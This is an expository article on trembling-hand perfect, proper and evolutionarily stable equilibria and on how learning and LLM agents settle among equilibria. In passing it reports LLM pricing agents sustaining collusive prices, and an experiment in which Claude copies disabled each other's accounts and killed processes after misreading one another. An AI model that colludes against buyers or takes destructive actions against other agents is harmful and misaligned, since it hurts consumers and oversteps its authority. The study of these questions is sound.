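# Which equilibria among learning AI agents survive noise, mistakes, and mutation

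## Games, learning rules and the kinds of noise

When agents repeatedly make choices that affect one another, and each adjusts to what the others do, their behaviour tends to settle into a stable pattern, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and the players may do far better in one than in another, so it matters which one they reach and whether they stay there. Real agents make mistakes, experiment and misread one another, and sometimes a new agent with different habits replaces an old one. Economists and evolutionary biologists developed theories about which equilibria persist under such disturbances, and researchers now apply them to software that learns from experience and to agents built on language models.

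Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets in which four copies of one DeepSeek language model each priced a product for 200 periods. Every copy was told to maximise long-run profit, and none could communicate with the others. A unit cost 1.00 to make. If each seller chose its best price given the other three, they would all charge 1.33, while a single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05. In half of the 20 runs, the sellers undercut one another a cent at a time and settled between 1.21 and 1.43. In the other half, they settled between 1.6 and 2.2. The runs differed only in the random sampling the model uses to choose its words.

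One of these sellers might mistype a price, try out a discount, or switch to another vendor's model. It is not obvious which of the two routines would recover, and the answer might depend on the disturbance. This is hard to work out in a four-firm market, so most of the theory starts from two much smaller games.

### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer but are tempted by a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to a version with two hunters. If both go for the stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

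| Your action | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, because a hunter who switches drops from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is another, because a hunter who switches drops from 3 to 0. These two equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who changes alone does worse. In a third equilibrium, each player hunts stag with probability 3/4. It is not strict, because stag and hare then have the same expected payoff, so a player loses nothing by shifting towards either.

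Harsanyi and Selten proposed two standard criteria for choosing between equilibria, which conflict in this game. The payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, and here it is stag. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best when the other player is equally likely to take either action. In that case stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so hare is risk-dominant. If the other player hunts stag with probability $p$, stag earns $4p$ on average and hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only when $p$ is above 3/4.

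*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) calls that last number the size of stag's basin of attraction. The term usually means the set of starting points from which a learning process without noise ends in a given state. The two uses agree when a large population always plays the best reply to its current mix, because it then goes to all-stag from any start with more than three quarters hunting stag. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 human subjects and found that neither of the Harsanyi–Selten criteria predicts what people do. In games where stag was not risk-dominant, the share choosing it by the eighth period ranged from 0% in some sessions to 100% in others. Stag hunting was, however, more common when stag's basin was larger. So risk dominance is better read as a measure of how much doubt about others'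 choices an equilibrium can withstand than as a prediction of what people will choose.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player cooperates or defects, and the game has only one equilibrium when played once. In the usual notation, the payoffs here are T = 5 (the temptation to defect on a cooperator), R = 3 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 1 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff).

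| Your action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and a strict one, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Firms in Lee's market face a similar temptation. When all four charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per period. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each.

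### What repetition adds

If the same two players meet repeatedly, defecting now can lower a player's payoffs in later rounds. How much those later payoffs matter depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. A steady payoff of 3 per round is then worth $3/(1-\gamma)$ in total, or 30 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that there will be another round.

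Two players rarely need to remember every past round, even if they can, and much of the research restricts them to memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the last round. Such a strategy has to cover four situations. In the table below, the first letter is the player's own last action and the second is the partner's, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Strategy | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
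|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | C | C | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last action. Grim trigger, as *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it, defects for good after the partner's first defection. The memory-one version in the table also keeps defecting after its own defection, even an accidental one. WSLS, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or a 0. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) brought it to prominence through evolutionary simulations. The opening moves in the first-move column generally have no effect on long-run payoffs once actions are noisy and play goes on forever, as *Adaptive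 coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024) points out.

Skyrms showed that repetition can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If players with the payoffs above can choose only grim trigger or always defect, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, two grim players earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When a defector meets a grim player, the defector gets 14 and the grim player gets 9. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself. With these payoffs, the cooperative equilibrium exists once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.5, but always defect stays risk-dominant until $\gamma$ reaches 0.6. Repetition thus replaces a game with one bad equilibrium with a game that has a good one and a bad one, and players can still end up in the bad one.

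### How the agents learn

Nobody hands a learning agent the payoff table. In Q-learning, the rule in most of the theoretical work, the agent keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each round it observes its payoff $r$ and the new situation $s'$, and moves the estimate a little way towards what it has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

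The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far an estimate moves toward the value of each new experience. Suppose an agent's estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation is 20. It defects and earns 5, and the best action in the next situation has an estimated value of 18. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the experience is worth 5 + 0.9 × 18 = 21.2. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 20 to 21.2, which brings it to 20.12.

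A memory-one learner in the prisoner's dilemma needs eight such numbers, one for each of two actions in each of four situations. In each situation it plays the action with the higher number, so it has sixteen possible strategies. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui, 2021) found that only three of these, always defect, grim trigger and WSLS, can sustain themselves when both players learn. Tit-for-tat cannot, because a player learning against it does not learn to play tit-for-tat. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in a similar game, a player facing tit-for-tat learns to always cooperate if it values the future enough, and otherwise to always defect.

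Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give the condition for WSLS to hold as $\gamma > (T-R)/(R-P)$, provided exploration is rare. The textbook payoffs ($T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$) only just fail this condition, since $\gamma$ would have to exceed 1. A player who defects once against a WSLS partner gets 5, then 1 while both defect, and then cooperation resumes. Continued cooperation would have earned 3 in each of those two rounds. The gain of 2 comes one round before the loss of 2, so defecting is profitable for any $\gamma$ below 1. If $T$ is lowered from 5 to 4, WSLS holds for any $\gamma$ above one half.

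An agent that always took its best-rated action might never find out that another was better, so learners explore. Epsilon-greedy exploration takes the best-rated action most of the time and, with a small fixed probability $\varepsilon$, a random one. With $m$ actions available,

$$P(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/m & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest } Q(s,a) \\ \varepsilon/m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

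Papers define $\varepsilon$ differently. Geng and colleagues draw the random action from all the actions, so with two actions, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 produces the worse-rated one 5% of the time. Bertrand and colleagues define $\varepsilon$ as the chance of taking the worse-rated action, so the same $\varepsilon$ produces it 10% of the time.

Softmax choice, also called logit choice, takes account of how much worse an action looks:

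$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(Q(s,a)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{b}\exp\left(Q(s,b)/\tau\right)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness, and the sum runs over all actions. The two rules behave differently in the stag hunt. Suppose the estimates equal the one-round payoffs and $\tau$ is 0.5. When everyone else hunts stag, hunting hare lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a softmax player does it about 12% of the time. When everyone else hunts hare, hunting stag lowers the payoff by 3, and a softmax player does it about 0.25% of the time. Epsilon-greedy players deviate equally often in both cases.

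Language-model agents draw each word from a softmax over the model's scores for possible next words. They have no table of Q-values, and these scores don't estimate profit, so mistakes that lose more profit aren't necessarily rarer.

### Four kinds of disturbance

A slip, also called a tremble or an implementation error, is an action that the player's strategy did not call for. For memory-one strategies, *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (2021) gives the probability that a player actually cooperates as $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that it means to cooperate and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that it does the opposite of what it meant to do. At a 5% slip rate, WSLS cooperates 95% of the time where the table has a C and 5% of the time where it has a D. Slips need not be symmetric. In *Exact conditions for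 evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a study of cooperation based on reputation, intended cooperation can fail, for instance because a player lacks the resources, but intended defection always succeeds.

Misreading is an error about what another player did, which *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) calls a perception error. After a slip, both players see the same action and can respond to the same history, but after a misreading, one player remembers mutual cooperation while the other remembers a betrayal. A strategy that relies on both players sharing the same history may then fail.

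Language-model agents can misread each other's motives as well as their actions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, without knowing about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began disabling accounts and killing processes. Even so, 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Standard models of perception error cover misread actions but not mistaken beliefs about why another agent acted.

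Exploration and slips can look the same to a partner, who sees an unexpected defection either way. But an explorer chose to experiment and learns from the result. Learning also adds randomness, because agents estimate values from limited experience. Geng and colleagues found that these fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of interactions an agent averages over before each update, so four times the data halves them. The fluctuations are not always harmful, since in a stag hunt that started from mutual defection, agents with less data per update moved to cooperation sooner.

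Mutation changes the strategy itself, through error, experiment or replacement, so a single mutation can affect every later round. In deployed software, the obvious case is a firm changing the model behind its agent. Lee's results suggest that such a change could matter a lot. Prices stabilized in 14 of the 20 runs with only DeepSeek sellers, but in only 2 of 20 when two of the four sellers used a small GPT model. But Lee mixed the models from the first period and did not swap them into a market that had already settled.

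### One disturbance or noise that never stops

Any of these can happen once or repeatedly, and the two cases need different tests. For a single disturbance, the test is whether play returns to where it was. Both equilibria of the stag hunt pass easily. If one hunter in a population of a hundred switches, in either direction, everyone else's best reply stays the same and the hunter who switched does worse than the rest. A similar test, used in theories of trembles, is whether a strategy remains a best reply when the other players make very rare mistakes.

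An equilibrium is harder to sustain under noise that never stops, because eventually enough mistakes coincide to push the population out of it. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) drew this contrast in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* and studied mutations that can occur in every period. No equilibrium lasts forever under such mutations, so it is more useful to ask what share of the time the population spends at each one. In the stag hunt, roughly a quarter of the hunters must switch by mistake to move the population from stag to hare, but three quarters must switch to move it back, so in their model the population spends most of its time at hare in the long run. Many learning programs fall between the two cases, since their designers reduce exploration over time and the noise dies away.

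### Lasting is not the same as good

None of these tests measures whether an outcome is worth keeping. Hare hunting holds up well under noise but gives each hunter 3 when both could have had 4. An outcome can even persist while hurting everyone. In 4 of Lee's 20 markets with four copies of Google's Gemini, the price got stuck at 3.00, far above the monopoly level, and each firm earned less than half its competitive profit. By Lee's demand formula, a firm that alone cut its price to 2.00 would have raised its profit from about 0.03 to 0.49. The price was therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although the agents described it in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

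Payoff dominance is no safeguard either, because it depends only on the players' payoffs. In a pricing game the players are the sellers, and "cooperate" means keep the price up. The equilibrium that is best for all of them is collusion, which keeps prices above the competitive level at buyers' expense, with or without an agreement. In Lee's market, the share of demand that goes unserved rises from under 2% at the competitive price to almost 24% at the monopoly price, and those who still buy pay about 50% more. A strategy that forgives mistakes and restores cooperation after each one would be very good at keeping prices high in that market.

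## Perfect and proper equilibrium, which allow for players' mistakes

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy, provided that everyone else follows theirs exactly. The definition puts no condition on how players would respond to a mistake, so some equilibria depend on responses that no player would want to carry out. *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) gives an example that one can read as a firm deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives both 0, or make room, which gives the entrant 3 and the incumbent 1.

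In one equilibrium the incumbent plans to fight and the other firm stays out. Planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff, because nobody enters. But suppose the other firm enters by mistake one time in a hundred. The incumbent then gets 0.01 less per game on average by planning to fight than by planning to make room. It should therefore plan to make room, and the other firm should then enter on purpose.

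### Selten's perfect equilibrium

Reinhard Selten turned this into a general test. In 1965 he had used the word "perfect" for a condition he later decided was too weak. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he called that use premature and proposed what economists now call trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

Selten supposed that a player has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of a momentary lapse. If $s_i(a)$ is the probability with which player $i$ means to take action $a$, and $m_i(a)$ is the probability of $a$ during a lapse, the player actually takes $a$ with probability

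$$(1-\varepsilon)\,s_i(a) + \varepsilon\, m_i(a).$$

Every action has some chance of occurring in a lapse, and the theory leaves the rest of $m_i$ open. An equilibrium $s$ is perfect if one can find a sequence of strategy profiles $s^1, s^2, \dots$ that converges to $s$, in which every action always has positive probability, and such that for every player $i$, every action $a$ and every $k$,

$$u_i(s_i, s^k_{-i}) \ge u_i(a, s^k_{-i}).$$

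Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff and $s^k_{-i}$ is what the other players do, including their slips. Each player's strategy is a best reply both to what the others intend and to what they do when they slip a little in some particular way. This only has to hold for one pattern of slips, so the test is fairly easy to pass.

Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium. For two-player games in which both players choose once, at the same time, van Damme proved that an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. In the entry game, making room weakly dominates fighting.

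When a game has several moves, it also matters whose slips a player takes into account. In another of van Damme's examples, player 1 can keep the next move or hand it to player 2. Either way, whoever moves next can secure a payoff of 1 for player 1, or slip and leave both players with 0. If player 1 thinks it is more likely to slip than player 2, it should hand over the move. If it counts only the other player's slips, it should keep the move. Q-learning behaves in the second way because its update values the next situation by the best-rated action there, as if the agent would never explore again. A variant called SARSA updates on the action the agent actually takes next, so it counts the agent's own slips as well.

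### Myerson's three-action game

Suppose two players each choose $a$ or $b$, and each gets 1 if both choose $a$ and 0 otherwise. Both choosing $b$ is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not perfect, because $a$ is the better choice if there is any chance that the other player chooses $a$ by mistake. Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, showed that adding an action to the game can make this equilibrium perfect. Dán (2025) still teaches with his example in *Computational Game Theory*. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one player's payoffs.

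| Your action | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | −9 |
| b | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| c | −9 | −7 | −7 |

Nobody has a good reason to play $c$, since $b$ weakly dominates it. But suppose the other player intends $b$ and slips to $a$ with probability $p_a$ and to $c$ with probability $p_c$. Playing $a$ then earns $p_a - 9p_c$ and playing $b$ earns $-7p_c$, so the advantage of $a$ over $b$ is

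$$p_a - 2p_c.$$

Action $a$ beats $b$ only if slips to $a$ are more than twice as likely as slips to $c$. If the two slips are equally likely, $b$ is the better choice, and so $(b,b)$ is now perfect. An action that neither player wants has rescued an equilibrium in which both get 0 when they could have had 1. (Both playing $c$ is a Nash equilibrium too, but not a perfect one.)

Myerson's remedy was to restrict the slips. For a small number $\varepsilon$, a strategy profile $s^\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon$-proper if every action has positive probability and, for any two actions $x$ and $y$ of any player $i$,

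$$u_i(x, s^\varepsilon_{-i}) < u_i(y, s^\varepsilon_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; s^\varepsilon_i(x) \le \varepsilon\, s^\varepsilon_i(y).$$

A proper equilibrium is the limit, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, of strategy profiles in which each player takes every action with positive probability but takes a worse action at most $\varepsilon$ times as often as a better one, however small the difference in payoff.

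Near $(b,b)$, playing $a$ by mistake lowers a player's payoff by almost nothing, while playing $c$ by mistake lowers it by about 7. The condition therefore requires $p_c \le \varepsilon p_a$. When $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $p_a$ exceeds $2p_c$, which makes $a$ strictly better than $b$. The same condition then requires each player to play $b$ at most $\varepsilon$ times as often as $a$. This is impossible if both players nearly always play $b$, which leaves $(a,a)$ as the only proper equilibrium.

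Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that all proper equilibria are perfect. He had already presented the idea in a 1974 student paper, which he wrote independently of Selten and published in 1996 as *An early paper on the refinement of Nash equilibrium*.

### How exploration rules treat the bad equilibrium

Selten's formula for lapses is also the formula for epsilon-greedy exploration when $m_i$ is spread evenly over the actions. Harsanyi and Selten called equilibria that pass the test under such even trembles "uniformly perfect", and $(b,b)$ is one of them. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the random action is drawn from all three, a partner who prefers $b$ plays $a$ and $c$ one time in thirty each. Against that partner, $b$ earns −0.233 on average and $a$ earns −0.267. Two epsilon-greedy learners who both rate $b$ highest and have accurate estimates will keep rating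 it highest.

The margin is only a thirtieth of a point, though, and real estimates are not that accurate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single round in which the partner explores $c$ lowers a learner's estimate for $b$ by nearly 0.7, so $a$ can easily look better for a while. If both learners play $a$ at the same time, it earns 0.63 on average while $b$ earns −0.23, a much larger gap for errors to reverse. In theory, even exploration gives learners no systematic reason to leave $(b,b)$, but this does not guarantee that they will stay.

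Softmax learners move away from $b$ and towards $a$. Suppose both players start by always choosing $b$ and the temperature is 0.5. Against $b$, actions $a$ and $b$ each earn 0, while $c$ earns 7 less. A softmax learner therefore plays $a$ and $b$ half the time each and $c$ less than once in a million rounds. When the partner plays $a$ half the time, $a$ earns 0.5 more than $b$, so both players shift further towards $a$ and settle at playing it about 84% of the time. This share rises towards 100% as the temperature falls.

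Softmax can remove $(b,b)$ only if it makes more harmful slips much rarer, not just slightly rarer. Velez and Brown (2018), in *Empirical equilibrium*, studied a weaker requirement, that a player takes one action more often than another only if it earns more. Under that rule, slips to $a$ could be 1.5 times as common as slips to $c$, and $(b,b)$ would survive. They also varied how much worse $a$ does than $b$ against $c$, which is 2 in Myerson's table. If the difference is 1 or less, even their weaker requirement removes $(b,b)$. If it is 100,000, they argue, people might sensibly avoid $a$ for fear that the other player will make a very rare slip to $c$. Yet $(b,b)$ is still not proper, because the definition lets the ratio between the two slips grow without limit.

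Agents that explore at a fixed temperature can behave like the people Velez and Brown have in mind. When the difference is 100,000 and the temperature is 1, a softmax partner who has settled on $b$ slips to $c$ about once in 1,100 rounds. That makes $a$ worse than $b$ by about 91 on average, so both players keep choosing $b$. At a temperature of 0.5, the partner slips less than once in a million rounds and $a$ is worse by only 0.08. The players start choosing $a$ nearly as often as $b$, and play then moves away from $(b,b)$. So a result about vanishing noise may be of little use for predicting how an agent that never stops exploring will behave.

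*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) mentions a more drastic case, the traveller's dilemma. Two travellers claim compensation for lost luggage, and the airline pays both of them the lower claim, with a small bonus for whoever made it and a small penalty for the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to make the lowest possible claim. For some sizes of the bonus and penalty, however, players who choose by softmax and expect the same of each other almost always claim near the maximum, so the noise in their choices gets them more compensation.

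### Where softmax departs from both tests

The limit of softmax play at low temperature is not always a proper equilibrium, even though softmax makes worse actions exponentially rarer. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the general theory of players who choose noisily and allow for one another's noise. They showed that as softmax noise goes to zero, behaviour approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria. That subset can include equilibria that are not even perfect. They gave an example, and Velez and Brown use a simple game that shows why this happens. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

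| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for the column player. The row player gets 2 from either row if the column player chooses left, but bottom earns nothing if the column player chooses right by mistake. Top therefore weakly dominates bottom, and the only perfect equilibrium is top and left.

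At a temperature of 0.5, a softmax column player slips to right about 2% of the time. Bottom then gives the row player an expected payoff only about 0.04 lower than top. This difference is small compared with the temperature, so the row player chooses bottom 48% of the time. As the temperature falls, the column player's slips become rare exponentially faster, so the payoff difference shrinks faster than the temperature does, and in the limit the row player chooses bottom half the time. An $\varepsilon$-proper player would hardly ever choose bottom, because the definition depends only on which action is better, not on how much better it is.

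Epsilon-greedy learners keep $(b,b)$ in Myerson's game, where softmax learners eliminate it, and eliminate the dominated action in this game, where softmax learners keep it. Because epsilon-greedy learners explore all actions equally often, the column player's slips to right are as common as any others, so top stays ahead by $\varepsilon$ and the row player rates it highest. Neither rule is more rational in general, and a designer who wants to know what a pair of agents will settle on has to work through the rule they actually use.

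### Why should costly mistakes be rarer?

Properness depends on assuming, without justification, that severe mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) criticizes this assumption and the players' passive role in Myerson's story, and it proposes a variant in which the players are more active.

The most developed reply is that players work harder to avoid expensive mistakes. Suppose a player can choose the probability $p(a)$ of each action but has to pay for precision, and so maximises

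$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \tau \sum_a p(a)\ln p(a).$$

The second term penalizes concentrating on one action. At the optimum, $u(a)-u(b) = \tau \ln\left[p(a)/p(b)\right]$ for any two actions, which rearranges to the softmax formula. *Homogeneity Bias* credits Mattsson and Weibull with deriving softmax from effort in this way. But this reply explains only why worse mistakes are rarer, while properness needs them to be rarer by an unlimited factor. Velez and Brown showed that with other cost functions, which also shrink to zero, the players can end up at $(b,b)$ in Myerson's game.

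A second reply, in *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, derives both perfect and proper equilibrium from the players' preferences instead of from mistakes. The tiny probabilities then describe how a rational player ranks unlikely events, and need not match how often anyone makes a mistake. This may work as an account of rationality, but it is not much use for predicting how software will behave.

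Evidence from people is mixed. Goeree and colleagues report that models with payoff-sensitive noise explain laboratory behaviour much better than other equilibrium models do. But Velez and Brown cite many experiments in which people keep choosing weakly dominated actions, which neither perfect nor proper equilibrium allows.

For a reinforcement learner, the objection is easier to settle because its developer can look up the exploration rule. But that rule doesn't cover every fault. A parser that occasionally drops the decimal point from an agent's output is as likely to turn a price of 1.80 into 180 as 1.00 into 100, however much each error lowers the agent's payoff. Assumptions that compare mistakes across agents are also doubtful. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* adds the requirement, which matters with three or more players, that a mistake that doesn't lower an agent's own payoff is more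 likely than another agent's mistake that does lower that other agent's payoff. Agents from different developers, running at different temperatures, could easily violate this requirement.

One could avoid the argument by requiring an equilibrium to survive every pattern of small trembles, but some games have no such equilibrium. In one that van Damme discusses, player 1 can take a safe payoff of 2 or enter a contest worth at most 1 to it. In the contest, each player picks a side, and player 2 wins if the sides differ. Player 1 should take the 2. But player 2's best plan for the contest depends on which side player 1 is more likely to pick after entering by mistake, so no single plan is best for all mistakes. This is one reason Kohlberg and Mertens proposed testing whole sets of equilibria together.

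### Strict equilibria pass, so stag and hare both survive

Strict equilibria survive every pattern of small trembles. Expected payoffs change only slightly when the other players' probabilities change slightly, so if the trembles are small enough, a player who switches strategy alone still earns less. Every strict equilibrium is therefore both perfect and proper. So is any equilibrium in which everyone uses an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that earns more than any rare mutant once nearly everyone uses it.

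Both pure equilibria of the stag hunt are strict. A hunter's best reply changes only when the other hunter's chance of hunting stag crosses three-quarters, and small trembles from either equilibrium don't move it that far. Both equilibria therefore pass both tests, although both hunters get a higher payoff from the stag equilibrium. Mutual defection in the one-round prisoner's dilemma is also strict, so the tests don't rule it out either.

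However, the stag equilibrium lies closer to that point than the hare equilibrium does, and this matters when the temperature is fixed. If two softmax hunters at temperature 0.5 each slip to hare 12% of the time, as they would with a partner who always hunts stag, the advantage of stag falls from 1 to about 0.5, so they slip 26% of the time. Hare becomes the better choice once a partner slips more than 25% of the time, so stag hunting collapses. Two softmax hunters can keep hunting stag only if the temperature is below about 0.28, but they can keep hunting hare at 0.5.

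This matters for agents that explore heavily at first and then lower their temperature. When both choose almost at random, hare earns 3 and stag earns about 2, so they start to favour hare. By the time the temperature has fallen to 0.28, where stag hunting could sustain itself, each hunts stag only about twice in 100,000 rounds, so with slow cooling they end at hare. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games, following softmax players from random play down to zero noise leads to a single equilibrium. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which equilibrium this path selects in two-by-two coordination games. The selection depends on starting from random play, and a pair already hunting stag at a low temperature would continue to do so as it cooled further.

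Trembles matter more in repeated games, where few equilibria are strict. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two grim-trigger players each earn 3 per round, but a player who always cooperates would earn the same against grim trigger. The two strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, and without mistakes neither player ever defects.

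## Evolutionary stability against a rare mutant

A population of grim-trigger players could slowly fill up with players who always cooperate, because both strategies earn the same as long as nobody defects. Trembles don't model this well, because a player who trembles goes back to its old strategy, while a mutant keeps its new one and meets other mutants once there are several. In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price devised a test based on such mutants for contests between animals.

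Write $u(\sigma,\mu)$ for the payoff of strategy $\sigma$ against strategy $\mu$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives Maynard Smith's definition. An incumbent strategy $\sigma$ is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy $\mu$, either

$$u(\sigma,\sigma) > u(\mu,\sigma)$$

or

$$u(\sigma,\sigma) = u(\mu,\sigma) \quad\text{and}\quad u(\sigma,\mu) > u(\mu,\mu).$$

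While mutants are rare, nearly everyone's partner is an incumbent, so a mutant that does worse against incumbents than they do against one another dies out. If it does equally well, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with mutants. In Myerson's three-action game, for example, a mutant playing $a$ in a population that plays $b$ gets 0 against incumbents, as they do against one another. But two such mutants get 1 when they meet, while an incumbent who meets a mutant still gets 0. The mutants spread, so $b$ is not an ESS. This conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about which mistakes are more likely.

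In the stag hunt, stag and hare are both strict equilibria, so each meets the first condition and is an ESS. The mixture that hunts stag three-quarters of the time is not an ESS. Every strategy earns 3 against it, so the tie-break applies, and the mixture fails because it earns 3.75 against a pure stag hunter, while another stag hunter earns 4.

Weibull (1998), in *What have we learned from evolutionary game theory so far?*, uses the term "invasion barrier" for the share of mutants below which incumbents still earn more than mutants. Stag pays better only when more than three-quarters of the others hunt it, so the barrier is 1/4 for a large stag-hunting population and 3/4 for a large hare-hunting one.

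A barrier of 1/4 is ample protection against one faulty agent, but it may not be enough against a software update. If 30 of 100 stag-hunting agents ran on the same model and an update turned them all into hare hunters, the other 70 would earn about 2.8 each, less than the 3 they would earn by hunting hare.

### Copying in place of reproduction

The definition does not require strategies to spread through reproduction. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, allowed for individuals that switch to whatever strategy is doing well. With AI agents, an operator might copy the prompt or trained policy of an agent that earns more than the operator's own. Users might switch to a model that gets better results, and a developer might retrain a model on records of the most successful runs.

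Taylor and Jonker's model of how a population changes is now called the replicator dynamics. If $x_i$ is the share of the population using strategy $i$, then

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\left[u(i,x) - \bar{u}(x)\right],$$

where $u(i,x)$ is what strategy $i$ earns against the current population and $\bar{u}(x)$ is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows, in percentage terms, at a rate equal to its lead over the average. With $x$ as the share hunting stag, the equation for the stag hunt is $\dot{x} = x(1-x)(4x-3)$. Stag and hare therefore have the same basins of attraction as in a population that always plays the best reply.

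Some simple copying rules produce this equation. Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* describes agents that occasionally compare payoffs with a randomly chosen agent and, if it earns more, copy its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a large population, each strategy's share then closely follows the replicator equation over any fixed period. Retraining on winners resembles another of Sandholm's rules, in which a new agent adopts a strategy with a probability proportional to the total payoff of everyone using it. In a single population, that rule produces the same path at a different speed.

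Weibull describes a result by Börgers and Sarin about agents that learn only from their own experience, repeating an action more often the higher its most recent payoff. If they adjust in small enough steps, they also track the replicator equation for a limited time, but in the long run they can end up always choosing one action by chance, even when all actions have the same payoff.

These models assume that agents copy whatever earns the most in the game. Users may instead choose an AI model because it is cheap or familiar, and then game payoffs have little influence on what spreads. What spreads also depends on whose payoffs count. If sellers copy the pricing agents that make the most profit, harm to buyers does not slow the spread of a collusive strategy.

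### How the ESS condition relates to other tests

Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from certain borderline cases, a population at an ESS returns to it after a small disturbance under their equation, which describes continuous change. The population may not return if it changes in discrete steps, because each step can overshoot. In one of their examples, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, an even mixture of the three strategies is an ESS but is unstable when generations are discrete. Retraining every agent at once, at long intervals, is closer to discrete change than to continuous change.

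With more than two strategies, a population can be stable under the replicator equation without being at an ESS. Taylor and Jonker give an example in which a group of mutants earns more on average than the incumbents, but one type within the group earns most of the gain. That type multiplies, which changes the group's composition, and the population returns to where it started. The group could keep its advantage only by sharing its payoffs. Animals could rarely do this, but a company that runs many agents might do it by pooling their earnings.

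An ESS also survives trembles. Weibull's 2012 lecture *Evolutionary Game Theory*, which refers students to van Damme's 1991 book, lists the result that if both players use the same ESS, they are in a proper equilibrium. Properness takes a longer proof, but it is fairly easy to show that the equilibrium is perfect. A strategy that weakly dominated the ESS would do at least as well as the ESS both against the ESS and against itself, which the definition of an ESS rules out. The ESS is therefore undominated, and van Damme showed that in two-player games any equilibrium in undominated strategies is perfect.

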